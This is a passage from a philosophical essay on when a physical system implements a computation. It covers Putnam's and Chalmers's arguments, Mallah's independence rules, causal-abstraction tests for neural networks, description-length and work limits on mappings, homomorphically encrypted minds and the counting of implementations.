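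The eight places and the pointer are separate regions, and all 256 combinations of weights give the correct answer. The scale therefore implements a one-step machine that tests whether a number is prime, though it only adds up weights. Whoever made the mapping had to work out the primes. Mallah adds that the labels can differ from digit to digit, so with suitable labels an empty scale "computes" that 17 is prime.

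The pointer's position preserves all eight digits, much as each region of the exploding system preserves everything that came before, but a single step is too short for an explosion. The example shows that Chalmers was too optimistic in thinking that only astronomically large objects would wrongly count as implementations. It is less of a threat to computational sufficiency, because a mind presumably needs a very long run, and the explosion would return if we chained scales together in the same way for many steps.

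Mallah also objects to the requirement of separate regions, because he thinks a definition of computation shouldn't depend on a feature of physics such as location in space. Chalmers has a related worry that in a computer with virtual memory, the data for one component may move from place to place. But we can't simply drop the requirement, because if any states of the whole system could stand for the value of any component, anything that implemented the corresponding automaton without parts would also implement the one with parts.

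Mallah's solution is to limit what we can infer from the physical states. The physical state behind a component's present value must not let us infer more about the earlier values that determined it than we could from the present value alone. The scale breaks this rule, because we can work out exactly which weights are present from a reading of 17 grams, whereas the answer "prime" only narrows the number to one of the 54 primes below 256. The physical state behind one component also must not let us infer the present values of the others, a rule that achieves most of what requiring separate regions would. Clock-and-dial mappings break both rules, because anyone who can read the clock and the dial can work out the value of every component.

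These rules can exclude components that seem legitimate. In a grid of lamps with exactly one lit, the row and the column of the lit lamp seem to be two separate facts, but both depend on the same lamps, so they could not count as two components under the rules. Mallah adds exceptions for cases like this and for other kinds of cases. The resulting definition is more careful than Chalmers's but much less simple.

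Sprevak has a different objection, that lists of components don't capture every way of computing. A Turing machine separates the data on its tape from the internal states that control what happens to the data. When we rewrite it as a combinatorial-state automaton, both become entries in one list. The two machines produce the same outputs, but Sprevak wants a description that fully preserves *how* the original machine produces them. This matters to psychologists, who often disagree about how a system produces its outputs. The objection may also matter to computational sufficiency, if a mind depends on something the list omits, but it gives no reason to think that rocks compute.

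Scheutz (1999) argues in *When Physical Systems Realize Functions* that no account that matches physical states with computational states can overcome Putnam's theorem. He proposes starting instead from the functions that physical systems realise. His earlier wall construction used automata without parts, for which Chalmers agrees the conditions are too easy to meet. It doesn't show that a wall could pass the eight tests in the table.

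Scheutz's later definition of implementation, in *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?* (2001), causes Chalmers more difficulty. It does not distinguish between certain systems that can match each other's transitions but differ in structure. Scheutz concludes that causal and computational complexity are different things. Chalmers hopes that minds depend on causal organisation and that a computational description captures that organisation. If Scheutz is right, the description may leave part of it out.

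### Information, function and meaning

Several philosophers have proposed other kinds of conditions. Anderson and Piccinini's *robust mapping account* (2024) also relies on information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the account's three conditions, which we can apply to the rock that warms in the morning sun while we map alternate temperatures to 0 and 1.

- *Every value needs a physical state.* For each variable in the computation, some part of the system must have states that map to each of its values. The rock passes, since it has temperatures for both 0 and 1.
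- *Transitions must match.* If one physical state follows another, the computational states that they map to must follow each other too. The rock passes this as well, as long as it keeps warming.
- *The physical state must be exactly as informative as the computational state.* Knowing which physical state the system is in must not tell us more, or less, about the course of the computation than knowing the computational state. The rock fails. If we know only that the machine is in state 0, we can't tell whether this is the first 0 or the second, but the temperature tells us.

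The condition about information explains what is wrong with the rock without appealing to whether the temperatures in a group are "natural". But it would not have excluded the adding machine's run from 11 until it halts. No configuration occurs twice in that stretch, so once we know the configuration, the rock's exact state adds no information about the run. In that case the rock fails because nothing in it corresponds to the separate cells of the tape, or to the thousands of configurations that never came up.

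We also have to decide how finely to describe a system's states. The exact voltage in a chip may carry faint traces of earlier values, and if those count as information, perhaps no laptop passes. Mallah's own rules face the same difficulty, which he solves by treating each range of readings as a single value. He is also more permissive about cases like the rock. On his account, a clock that only moves forward does implement a machine that alternates between 0 and 1. He thinks this is harmless, because the alternating value could feed into a further, non-trivial step of a computation only if something in the system really alternated.

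The *mechanistic account*, developed by Gualtiero Piccinini, requires a computing system to be a mechanism whose parts have functions, as the parts of a digestive system do. The mechanism's function must be to process something according to a rule that could be implemented in different materials. The rock does not compute on this account because its parts have no functions. Miłkowski (2011) largely agrees with Chalmers about structure but complains that Chalmers pays too little attention to what is implemented. A mechanistic account can supply that detail by describing the mechanism.

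A system can go wrong only if it has a function. Suppose a faulty laptop runs the adding machine on 11 and halts with 11 still on the tape. Its owner would say that it has *miscomputed*, and the mechanistic account agrees with this, whereas on a causal account the laptop has correctly implemented some other computation.

But a mechanist has to explain where functions come from. If they depend on history, such as what a designer intended or what natural selection favoured, then an exact copy of your brain that came together by accident would not compute anything. Although the copy would behave exactly as you do, a defender of computational sufficiency could not appeal to its computations to show that it has a mind. If functions depend only on what the parts do now, the copy computes, but it becomes harder to say which of the many things a rock's parts do are not functions.

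On a *semantic account*, such as Shagrir's, only states that represent something can be computational states. One reason to add this condition is that a system's structure may not settle which computation it performs. For example, a device might have two inputs, each of which can be a low, medium or high voltage. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If we count only high voltages as 1, the device computes "and", because its output is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1. If we count medium voltages as 1 too, it computes "or". Both mappings are simple, and both would hold for all nine combinations of inputs.

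Shagrir's *Computation Implementation Cognition* argues that existing theories of implementation allow a single system to implement different complex automata at the same time, which he thinks challenges computational sufficiency. If each automaton is enough for a mind, there seem to be two minds in one piece of matter. Chalmers accepts that this could happen. He would expect two minds in a computer that ran two sufficiently advanced AI programs at once, and he suggests that a mind belongs to a pair consisting of a system and an automaton. Two minds in one computer are easier to accept when the programs use different parts of it than when the same events make up both computations, as in the device with three voltages.

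On a semantic account, the device computes "and" or "or" depending on what its voltages represent. Critics object that computer scientists define computations without mentioning representation. Piccinini adds that we may need a way of identifying computations that doesn't involve meaning before we can say which representations are relevant. It is also hard to say which uses of representations count as computation. Painting a picture and recording a speech both involve representations, but few people would call either a computation.

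### Everything computes something

Under Chalmers's conditions, a rock still implements some automata, but not every automaton. Every object implements the automaton that has a single state and always stays in it, and most objects implement some two-state automata. The view that every physical system performs some computation, but only a limited range of them, is called *limited pancomputationalism*. Chalmers and Scheutz both accept it.

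On this view, which computations a system implements doesn't depend on which ones we choose to describe. Computational sufficiency needs only this much objectivity. If a rock implements only trivial automata, and a mind requires a very complex one, then computational sufficiency doesn't imply that the rock has a mind.

The main objection is that computers and rocks then compute in the same sense, even though engineers have to work hard to make computers compute. The claim that the brain computes also seems less interesting if it is true of hurricanes. Defenders reply that saying a brain computes is about as uninformative as saying it has a shape, and that the interesting question is *which* computation a system performs.

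Another objection is that the same system seems to perform different computations depending on how we model it. We can model a galaxy, for example, with large or small cells and long or short time steps. Some defenders accept that the galaxy performs all of these computations. Others look for one description that is more fundamental than the rest, perhaps at the lowest level of physics.

Anderson and Piccinini object that the models don't fit well enough to count. Even in a circuit designed to compute, we ignore most of what the particles are doing when we map its states to 0s and 1s. A computational description of an ordinary object is even less likely to reflect its full causal structure. This counts against the claim that computation simply *is* causal structure, but not against Chalmers's definition, which requires the system to have the computation's structure but allows it to have other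 structure too.

### The printed record

The simple mapping account could not exclude the sheet of paper left after somebody has worked through the adding machine's run by hand. The counterfactual condition excludes the four rows written on it, because the rows don't depend on one another and most configurations have no row. But the sheet itself still meets the condition if we treat each configuration as a single unit. Some of the carbon in paper is radioactive, so its decay can serve as a clock, and any ink mark can serve as a dial. By Chalmers's proof, the sheet then implements the adding machine and every other automaton without input, as would any sheet with ink on it, whatever the writing says.

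If each component must have its own region, this trick no longer works. The printed symbols do occupy separate regions, but they don't affect one another, so the rows still fail. The sheet does implement a combinatorial-state automaton whose rule leaves every component unchanged. If someone had added a mark, it would have stayed, and the other marks would not have changed. A limited pancomputationalist can therefore agree that the sheet performs a computation, but only one that keeps its marks as they are.

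Mallah also allows for computations without time. In these, the laws of physics must imply that if one group of components has certain values, another group has the values the rule gives. The printed rows fail this condition too, because a misprint would not violate any law of physics.

On the robust mapping account, the rows do not count as an implementation because no physical process leads from one to the next and most of the configurations are missing. On the mechanistic account, the sheet may have the function of storing the result, but it has no part whose function is to turn one row into another.

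A semantic account is the least helpful. The symbols on the sheet represent a machine's configurations as clearly as anything in a computer does, so if meaning were the only requirement, the sheet would count as an implementation. To exclude it, the account must also require that something *process* the symbols, or include one of the causal conditions.

Marks on paper can pass Chalmers's test for implementation while the calculation is still going on. Chalmers argues that in Searle's Chinese room, the man's rule-following connects the marks so that different marks would have led to different results. He therefore expects the room to contain a second mind besides the man's, if the program is one that suffices for a mind.

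## Can experiments show which algorithm a neural network implements?

Chalmers's conditions concern what a system would have done if one of its parts had been in a different state. This is very hard to check in a brain, but in an artificial neural network it takes only a few lines of code. Such a network is a program made up of layers of units. Each unit holds one number, and the numbers in one layer determine those in the next. Researchers can read any of these numbers, overwrite it, and let the network continue from there.

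In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) draw on this kind of research to define implementation more precisely, using a relation called *causal abstraction*. It requires a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables, and changing a network state must have the same effect, under that map, as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm.

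### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network receives three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and outputs their total. We suspect that its algorithm first stores the sum S = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. Correct totals don't confirm this, because the network would get the same totals if it added *b* and *c* first.

To find out, we run the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (10, 20, 5). In the algorithm, S is 3 for the first input and 30 for the second. If we run the algorithm on (1, 2, 3) but replace S with 30, it outputs 30 + 3 = 33. We then do the same to the network, copying whatever is supposed to stand for S from the second run into the first. If the map is right, the network should also output 33. Researchers call this an *interchange intervention*, and they score a map by the percentage of trials in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

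Here are three networks that add correctly, each with two units in its middle layer. The last two columns give the output for (1, 2, 3) when we replace one unit's number with its number from the other run.

| Network | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 replaced | Unit 2 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | *a* + *b* | *c* | 33 | 8 |
| Back | *a* | *b* + *c* | 15 | 26 |
| Mixed | 3(*a* + *b*) + 4*c* | 4(*a* + *b*) − 3*c* | 30.92 | 10.08 |

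The front network passes if we map its first unit to S. The back network fails under every map because its units don't determine *a* + *b*. They hold 1 and 5 for both the input (1, 2, 3) and the input (1, 4, 1).

The mixed network contains S, spread over both units, although it seems to fail too. Its output is (7 × unit 1 + unit 2) ÷ 25. We can recover S as (3 × unit 1 + 4 × unit 2) ÷ 25, and *c* as (4 × unit 1 − 3 × unit 2) ÷ 25. If we convert the units to S and *c*, replace S with 30 and convert back, the units hold 102 and 111, and the output is 33. Apart from a change of scale, the conversion just rotates the axes along which we measure the network's state.

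Trained networks tend to resemble the mixed one. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to detect whether the objects in two pairs match in both pairs or differ in both. Psychologists had suggested an algorithm that compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers couldn't find groups of units that stood for the intermediate results, but they found those results after rotating the axes. They used *distributed alignment search*, which *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes as learning axes along which interchange interventions produce the algorithm's outputs.

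Geiger and colleagues therefore propose a two-step definition of implementation. A *translation* redescribes the system in new coordinates without losing information, and we then group those coordinates into the algorithm's variables. The definition relates two mathematical models, so someone must first describe the physical system as a set of variables that affect one another. It does not specify which translations we may use.

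### Every algorithm for the same task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if every translation is allowed, the definition excludes almost nothing. Any network implements any algorithm, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite strings of text can;
- different inputs always produce different states in every layer;
- for every possible output, each layer has some state that leads to it;
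- the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer;
- the network already solves the task that the algorithm solves.

The last condition means that "any algorithm" covers only those that compute the same function as the network. A network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, doesn't count as playing chess. But if it meets the other conditions, it implements the algorithm that adds *a* and *b* first, the one that adds *b* and *c* first, and even one that stores *a* − *b* and then adds 2*b* + *c*.

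The proof relies on interventions producing combinations of values that never occur otherwise. Because different inputs produce different states, each state identifies its input. The translation gives these states new coordinates, each of which identifies the whole input. One coordinate can then stand for S, because the input determines S.

Suppose we take this coordinate from the run on (10, 20, 5) and the rest from the run on (1, 2, 3). No input produces that combination, so we can still choose which network state it corresponds to. We pick an unused state from which the network outputs 33, and do the same for every other combination. Each intervention then has the right effect because we worked out the effect beforehand and chose a state to match.

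Chalmers's exploding system also stored all its information in every region, but the regions had to keep growing. The coordinates in this proof don't have to grow, because a real number has infinitely many digits. Actual computers round numbers, so one coordinate could not distinguish infinitely many inputs, and the theorem strictly applies only to idealised networks.

### Why this is stronger than Putnam's theorem

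Putnam's theorem matched a rock to a single run and treated each state as one unit. The 2025 theorem gives every variable its own coordinate, and the map has to be right for all inputs and for interventions on several variables at once. (The interventions may only give a variable a value that it could take on some input, possibly after other interventions.)

The closest precedent is Putnam's weaker claim about systems with inputs. Chalmers replied that Putnam's mapping covered only the inputs the system actually received, but that reply doesn't work here. Geiger and colleagues add that the interventions are suitably independent of one another, so we can change one variable without changing the others. They think the result plausibly applies to every causal account that philosophers had previously proposed.

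I think this goes too far in Chalmers's case. He requires a separate physical region for each component, whereas a coordinate in the proof can depend on every unit in a layer. But if we require separate units, we also have to deny that the mixed network stores *a* + *b* and that the network trained to compare pairs implements the psychologists' algorithm. If we drop the requirement, we no longer know where in the network each variable is represented. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions doesn't show this.

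### Untrained networks

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such maps, using a second, reversible neural network. They started with a small network that was more than 99% accurate at the task of comparing two pairs. When they used rotations as maps, the scores fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the intermediate results are no longer easily accessible there. The reversible network's more flexible maps gave nearly perfect scores in every layer.

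The same small network scored over 80% with the most complex map before any training, when its settings were still random. But for an algorithm that copies the first object and then works out the answer, scores on the task, which has only two possible answers, stayed around 50% with every kind of map. The researchers suspect that their maps were not flexible enough.

A second experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm stores whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, then outputs the other name. Only the two largest of the four model sizes tested, with 160 million and 410 million adjustable numbers, learned the task. Yet the flexible maps scored 100% on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the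 task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex map scored almost perfectly throughout training.

An untrained model does not meet the theorem's last condition. It doesn't meet the definition of implementation either, since it gives the wrong name when nobody intervenes. Because such a model can still score perfectly on interventions, a perfect score can be worthless as evidence that a network implements the algorithm.

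This is partly because researchers train the maps using only the answer that each intervention should produce, as Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. Those answers usually come from a program that someone wrote before studying the network. A flexible enough map can learn to produce these answers itself, while the network does little more than preserve the names in the sentence and turn the final state into a word.

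### Are linear maps enough?

The most common response is to allow only *linear* maps, such as rotations, which multiply the units' numbers by constants and add the results. Geiger and colleagues list studies that used linear maps to find variables for arithmetic, factual recall, grammar and several other tasks. One reason to expect linear maps to work is that later parts of a system can easily use information that is available in linear form. In the Pythia experiment, linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance.

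But some networks store information in other ways. Researchers trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the networks encode a symbol's position in the size of their activations. No linear map can separate out this information. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model, but a rule that suits today's language models might not suit a brain.

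Linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. We can see this by adding a third unit to the back network. It holds a copy of *b* and has no effect on the output. We now map unit 1 + unit 3 to S, map unit 2 − unit 3 to *c*, and keep unit 3 as it is. For (1, 2, 3), the units hold 1, 5 and 2. Replacing S with 30 changes unit 1 to 28, and the output is 28 + 5 = 33. The same map works for every other pair of inputs. The network passes the test for storing *a* + *b*, although it adds *b* and *c*. (No rotation passes in this case, so the result depends on allowing other linear maps.)

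Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that this happens in real language models. They call such a variable a *parasite feature*, which combines a direction in the network's state that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. They prove that if both directions exist and separate the cases clearly enough, some linear map will pass the intervention test. Under stricter conditions, even a rotation will pass.

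One of their experiments used a made-up grammar rule that gives male subjects singular verbs and female subjects plural ones ("the woman next to the counter are"). No competent model of English follows this rule. They still found a map, for a Pythia model, under which changing the subject's gender changed the verb. The map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates.

Their other experiment tested a more believable hypothesis, that a language model stores whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. If it does, copying the stored value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64, which needs one, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the researchers found one with the right effects using the slightly more flexible maps. They then deleted the two dimensions that the map had picked out.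 The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. They warn that networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this is strong evidence rather than proof that the model doesn't use the variable.

This result counts against treating a linear map as *sufficient* for implementation. It suggests adding a requirement that the variable affect the output when nobody intervenes. The idle copy of *b* would fail this requirement, but so would the calculations in Chalmers's prime-tester, which always outputs zero.

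### New inputs and good explanations

Another proposal is that a map should also work on inputs other than those used to find it. The archaeologists' mapping of a lost computer passed a test like this, but our mapping of the rock did not. The flexible maps for Pythia did well on new sentences with familiar names, but scored low when Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a study in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task.

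It's unclear how new the inputs have to be. The parasite features also worked on examples that the researchers had held back. More basically, the map in the 2025 theorem is correct for *every* input, so testing on new inputs can't rule it out. Its only failing here is that nobody could be expected to discover it from a limited sample. Such tests are still good protection against fooling ourselves.

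Geiger and colleagues accept this consequence. They keep the unrestricted definition of implementation because the map really would let us control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they think the theorem's strange maps lack explanatory value. If we say that a child compares two pairs of shapes by comparing the objects within each pair, we expect the child to be able to do the same with arrows, once they can tell up from down. A map that is unrelated to how the system works gives us no reason to expect the system to handle new kinds of objects.

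This is a sensible policy for researchers who want to predict what a network will do, but it is less useful for computational sufficiency. On the unrestricted definition, an idealised network that meets the theorem's conditions and behaves like a mind implements every algorithm that produces that behaviour and fits into the network. We therefore can't use the algorithm to distinguish it from another such network with the same behaviour. Restricting the maps would restore the distinction, but Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to depend on the task, the kind of system and what we want to explain.

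## Can the complexity of the mapping decide what counts?

The flexible maps that scored perfectly on untrained language models had learned to produce the answers themselves. Putnam's mapping of a rock has a similar fault, because whoever makes it must already know the sequence of states the machine goes through. Both cases suggest that a mapping should count for less, or not at all, if it contains the computation it is supposed to reveal in the system. To apply this rule, we need a way to measure how much of the computation a mapping contains.

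### Description length

The standard measure is *description length*, also called Kolmogorov complexity. We choose a universal computer *U*, which can run any program. The description length of a string *x* is the length in bits of the shortest program *p* that makes *U* print *x*:

*K*(*x*) = min { |*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *x* }.

A million zeros have a short description, because a short program can print them, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly don't. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs more than ten bits shorter. So fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself.

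We can write a mapping as a program, so mappings have description lengths too. Suppose a machine runs for a million steps, and each configuration takes 1,000 bits to write down. A table that matches the run to a rock, interval by interval, needs a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, for the configurations alone. To read the same run from a laptop, we only need to specify which 1,000 places to look at and which voltages count as 1. If the places form a regular grid, a few hundred bits might be enough, and the same mapping would work for the next million steps.

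We can also measure how much the key contributes when we map a sandstorm to a mind. Anyone who has the run and the key can work out the sand's digits, so, apart from a small constant,

*K*(sand) ≤ *K*(run) + *K*(key).

If the sand supplies a billion random binary digits, their description length is about a billion bits. If a 10,000-bit program that includes the starting configuration generates the run, the key must supply the rest, about 999,990,000 bits.

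### A clock and a short program

The short description of the run becomes a problem when we replace the sand with a clock, because the mapping no longer needs a table. It can contain the 10,000-bit program and an instruction to read the clock, simulate that many steps and report the configuration. This mapping is little more than 10,000 bits long, and it would stay that size for a run of a trillion steps, whereas the table would fill 125 terabytes.

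We can satisfy the counterfactual condition by reading the starting configuration from a dial, which adds almost no bits to the description of the mapping. A limit of a million bits would therefore exclude the table and the sandstorm but allow Chalmers's clock and dial. A limit below 10,000 bits would exclude the clock, but it might also exclude a brain, if describing the relevant parts of its neurons takes more bits than that.

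Comparing rival mappings may work better than setting a fixed limit on complexity. Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, treats an interpretation of a physical system as a pair of functions. One maps the system's states to the states of an abstract machine, and the other maps the machine's inputs to things we could do to the system. If the machine would behave a certain way in other circumstances, the system must behave in the corresponding way in the corresponding circumstances. Millhouse then compares rival interpretations by their simplicity, with an allowance for the machine's complexity. Without this allowance, the best interpretation of any system would be a machine with only one state.

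A relative measure of this kind counts against treating the clock as an implementation. The clock's mapping has to contain the program, so it cannot be much shorter than a description of the machine the clock supposedly implements. The laptop stores the program in its memory, so a mapping of a few hundred bits can pick out a 10,000-bit program.

The comparison is less reliable for small machines. The adding machine's rule takes up three short lines, and saying which levers of a mechanical adder stand for which cells might take longer. If we reject every mapping that is longer than the machine's rule, the adder doesn't implement the computation it was built to perform. This matters less for computational sufficiency if minds require long programs.

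Description length also depends on *U*. If we switch to another universal computer, every description length changes by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two. Mathematicians can usually ignore the constant because they study what happens as strings become longer. A mind is a single finite case, so a constant of 20,000 bits could reverse a comparison between two descriptions whose lengths differ by 10,000 bits. In a programming language with a built-in command for the mind's whole program, the clock's mapping takes only a few bits to describe.

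We would reject that language as contrived, but we introduced description length to avoid relying on such judgements. *Computation in Context* accepts that systems implement computations only relative to a "labelling scheme", a way of regarding them computationally, and argues that there can be non-arbitrary grounds for choosing one. Those grounds may be enough for an engineer, but a defender of computational sufficiency needs grounds that don't depend on what is salient to the people describing the system.

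### Limiting the work

In an essay on what philosophers can learn from complexity theory, Scott Aaronson considers how much computation the mapping requires. His example is a waterfall whose physics takes each of *n* starting states, *s*ᵢ, to a different final state, *t*ᵢ. We can choose any rearrangement σ of the numbers from 1 to *n*, label *s*ᵢ with *i*, and label *t*ᵢ with σ(*i*). Under these labels, the waterfall "computes" σ, which could represent a chess program.

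Aaronson asks how we would use the waterfall to choose a chess move. We would have to convert the position on the board into a starting state, let the water fall, and convert the final state into a move. He conjectures that we could replace any such method with an equally good one that uses similar time and memory but no waterfall, which would mean that the conversions do all the computation needed to choose the move.

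Complexity theorists faced the same issue when comparing how hard problems are. One problem reduces to another if a solver for the second would let us solve the first. But if the reduction may use enough time to solve the first problem directly, it can ignore the solver, and the comparison is meaningless. Theorists therefore limit the reduction to far fewer resources, such as a working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Aaronson applies this to philosophy, arguing that anyone who claims a waterfall and a chess program are equivalent should have to show it by means too weak to play chess or simulate the waterfall.

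This excludes the mapping with the short program, because we have to simulate a million steps to read the millionth configuration from the clock. Reading it from the laptop takes 1,000 voltage checks, the same as for the first configuration.

But a limit on work does not exclude the billion-bit table, because we can find any configuration quickly by going to the right row. We therefore need a limit on length to exclude the table as well as a limit on work to exclude the simulation, and we have to decide how to trade one off against the other. A measure by the computer scientist Leonid Levin adds one bit to the length for each doubling of the running time. A million steps of simulation add only about 20 bits on this measure, so the clock again counts as an implementation.

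It is also unclear where to set the limit. Complexity theory mostly classifies families of problems whose size has no upper bound. Aaronson points out that perfect chess on an ordinary board takes about 10⁶⁰ steps, which is a constant and therefore formally "efficient". He replies that such huge constants are rare in practice. That is a good reason to trust the theory as a guide, but it doesn't establish how many steps a mapping may take before the system no longer counts as having a mind.

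One could also object that Aaronson's test considers how hard it would be for someone to use the waterfall, which shouldn't matter if having a mind doesn't depend on observers. Aaronson can reply that the amount of work a mapping requires is a mathematical fact, whoever does the work. This makes the criterion objective but doesn't explain why having a mind should depend on it.

### A simulation that nobody can read

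*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. In a toy example, the secret key is 50, and we encrypt 3 and 4 by adding the key to each, which gives 53 and 54. Somebody who has never seen the key can add these and return 107. We then subtract the key twice and get 7.

This toy scheme is easy to break and only handles addition. A *fully* homomorphic scheme also handles multiplication, which is enough for any program because we can build every logic circuit from the two operations. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, a mailing list post, applies this to a brain simulation. We turn the simulation into logic gates, then into additions and multiplications, and replace each operation with its encrypted version. Somebody else could then compute a year of the brain's activity from an encrypted starting state, without being able to read any of it, and send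 the result back for us to decrypt.

In a talk summarised in the LessWrong post *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson asked whether an encrypted simulation would be conscious if the key were lost. Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2025), argues in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* that it probably would. The argument assumes that an ordinary computer can be conscious.

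1. Encrypt the simulation but keep the key beside the computer. The encryption is now just another layer of software. When we decrypt the output, we get everything the simulated person would have produced, perhaps including papers about consciousness, so it would be odd if no consciousness had been involved.
2. Move the key away one centimetre at a time, until it is a light year from the computer. No single centimetre seems able to end a mind.
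3. Destroy the key. If that ended the mind, somebody's consciousness would depend on an event a light year away that makes no difference to anything happening near them.

The conclusion is that a mind could exist even if nobody could work out its contents from the physical facts in a reasonable time. A reasonable time here is one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size on a quantum computer. This depends on the encryption being secure, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

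Whether the encrypted simulation passes a limit on work depends on whether we count the work of applying the mapping or the work of finding it. If the mapping contains the key, applying it is easy, and reading the millionth configuration takes about as much decryption as reading the first. Finding the mapping without the key takes an impossible amount of work. But the mapping still exists after somebody destroys the last copy of the key, just as a lost civilisation's code still fits its computer.

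| System | What the mapping contains | Work to read the millionth configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Places and voltages, perhaps a few hundred bits | Check 1,000 voltages |
| Random sand | A key of about a billion bits | Look up and compare 1,000 digits |
| Clock | A program of 10,000 bits | Simulate a million steps |
| Encrypted simulation | An encryption key and a way to decrypt | Decrypt 1,000 bits |

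The encrypted simulation counts if we limit only the work of applying a mapping. If we limit the work of finding one, the simulation stops counting when the last copy of the key is lost, and we have to accept the strange dependence on distant events in the third stage. A defender of computational sufficiency should therefore prefer to limit only the work of applying the mapping.

jessicata draws a more ambitious conclusion from the difficulty of finding the mapping. Perhaps nobody could efficiently work out the mind's contents even from a complete description of reality. Otherwise, either reality has more computing power than physics suggests, or it contains high-level information that the physical description leaves out. Both of these would make strict physicalism false, and jessicata tentatively favours them over the first option.

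The first option may be less troubling than it looks. In the comments, J Bostock finds it the most intuitive of the three and sees no reason why someone who knew the physical state of a brain should be able to compute its contents efficiently. Similarly, a huge number painted on a wall determines its own factors, although nobody may be able to find them. jessicata argues that the encrypted person seems to have direct access to the hidden facts, while nobody has direct access to the factors. But this doesn't mean that an outsider must have an efficient way to work out those facts. In a comment on *Celene's thoughts on consciousness*, jessicata also denies that encrypted consciousness is paradoxical.

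Another commenter, Adele Lopez, suggests using description length to choose the right mapping. This doesn't exclude the encrypted simulation either. Description length ignores running time, so the shortest mapping might omit the key and try every possible key until one turns the computer's states into an orderly run instead of noise.

### Independent outputs

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, tries to block Putnam's argument by looking at the system's outputs. Choi defines a system's "intelligence density" as log *N* / *C*, where *C* is the length of the system's description and *N* is the number of *independent* outputs it can produce for different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one hardly shortens the description of the other.

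The measure distinguishes memorising from generalising. A table of all products up to 100 × 100 takes about 70,000 bits and has to grow to cover longer numbers. The school method of multiplication takes about 800 bits, by Choi's estimate, and works unchanged for numbers of any length.

According to Choi, relabelling a wall's states can't create independent outputs. If the wall's current state determines its next state, the next state is easy to describe given the current one. The wall also doesn't produce independent outputs in response to different inputs, so its intelligence density is about zero.

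The point about successive states is too broad, because it applies equally to a laptop. Each configuration of a deterministic program follows from the one before, as Choi's own account of iteration requires. The reply therefore has to rely on how a system responds to different inputs, but a canyon is a counterexample. If two people shout unrelated speeches into it, it returns two unrelated echoes. Its description stays the same however long the speeches are, so it seems to have unlimited independent outputs. We could also label the echo of "seven" as "prime" and the echo of "eight" as "not prime". To exclude those labels, we would have to count the computation done by the labelling, which means relying on the complexity of the mapping again.

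Choi is defining intelligence and explicitly sets consciousness aside. Even a completely successful definition would not settle whether a system with a high score has experiences.

### Counting implementations

Mallah's independence rules exclude the clock's mapping without limiting how long the mapping is or how much work it does. Mallah also restricts the mapping's timing. Mallah (2007), in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*, considers a digital clock that counts in binary and returns to zero at the end, so that it eventually reaches every state from any other. The machine with components *x*, *y* and *z* has a rule that takes 001 to 010, 010 to 101 and 011 to 111. A three-digit clock makes these changes after one, three and four ticks. If we may choose a different waiting time for each state, the clock satisfies all eight rows of the machine's table. Mallah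 therefore requires that the time of the next reading not depend on the present state, which excludes the clock because no single waiting time fits every row.

Mallah's main purpose in that paper is to count implementations, in order to work out what you should expect to see in a universe with many observers. He proposes that the quantity of each kind of conscious experience is proportional to the number of implementations of the corresponding computation. He hoped to explain the probabilities of quantum mechanics in this way.

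The number of implementations in one computer can be very large. Imagine a computer whose switches can take any whole-number setting from −*n* to *n*. In practice, every switch is at −*s* or +*s*, and the computer treats these as the two values of a bit. A mapping might cover only settings of size 1, 3 and 6, or only those of size 2, 3 and 11, and any such list that includes *s* gives a legitimate implementation. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ lists that include *s*, so with *n* = 20, one computer would contain 524,288 implementations. If the computer were conscious and each implementation counted as a separate mind, it could claim a vote for each one.

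Mallah proposes counting only implementations that are independent of each other. On one version of this rule, each implementation must be able to start in any of its states, whatever states the others start in. Two separate laptops pass this test, but the lists fail because they all depend on the same switches. The number of implementations then usually matches the number of machines, regardless of the switches' size.

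The rule's implications are less clear in quantum mechanics, where the count may be infinite and the ratios can depend on how we take a limit. Mallah admits that the resulting probabilities might contradict experiment. That would at least make computationalism falsifiable, which few philosophical theories of implementation are.

### Weighting observers by their descriptions

Another proposal gives every observer a weight instead of deciding which ones exist. Its name is UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", and it grew out of discussions between Wei Dai, Hal Finney and others on an internet mailing list. On this view, we consider all programs that output a particular observer's experience at a moment, and add up their weights:

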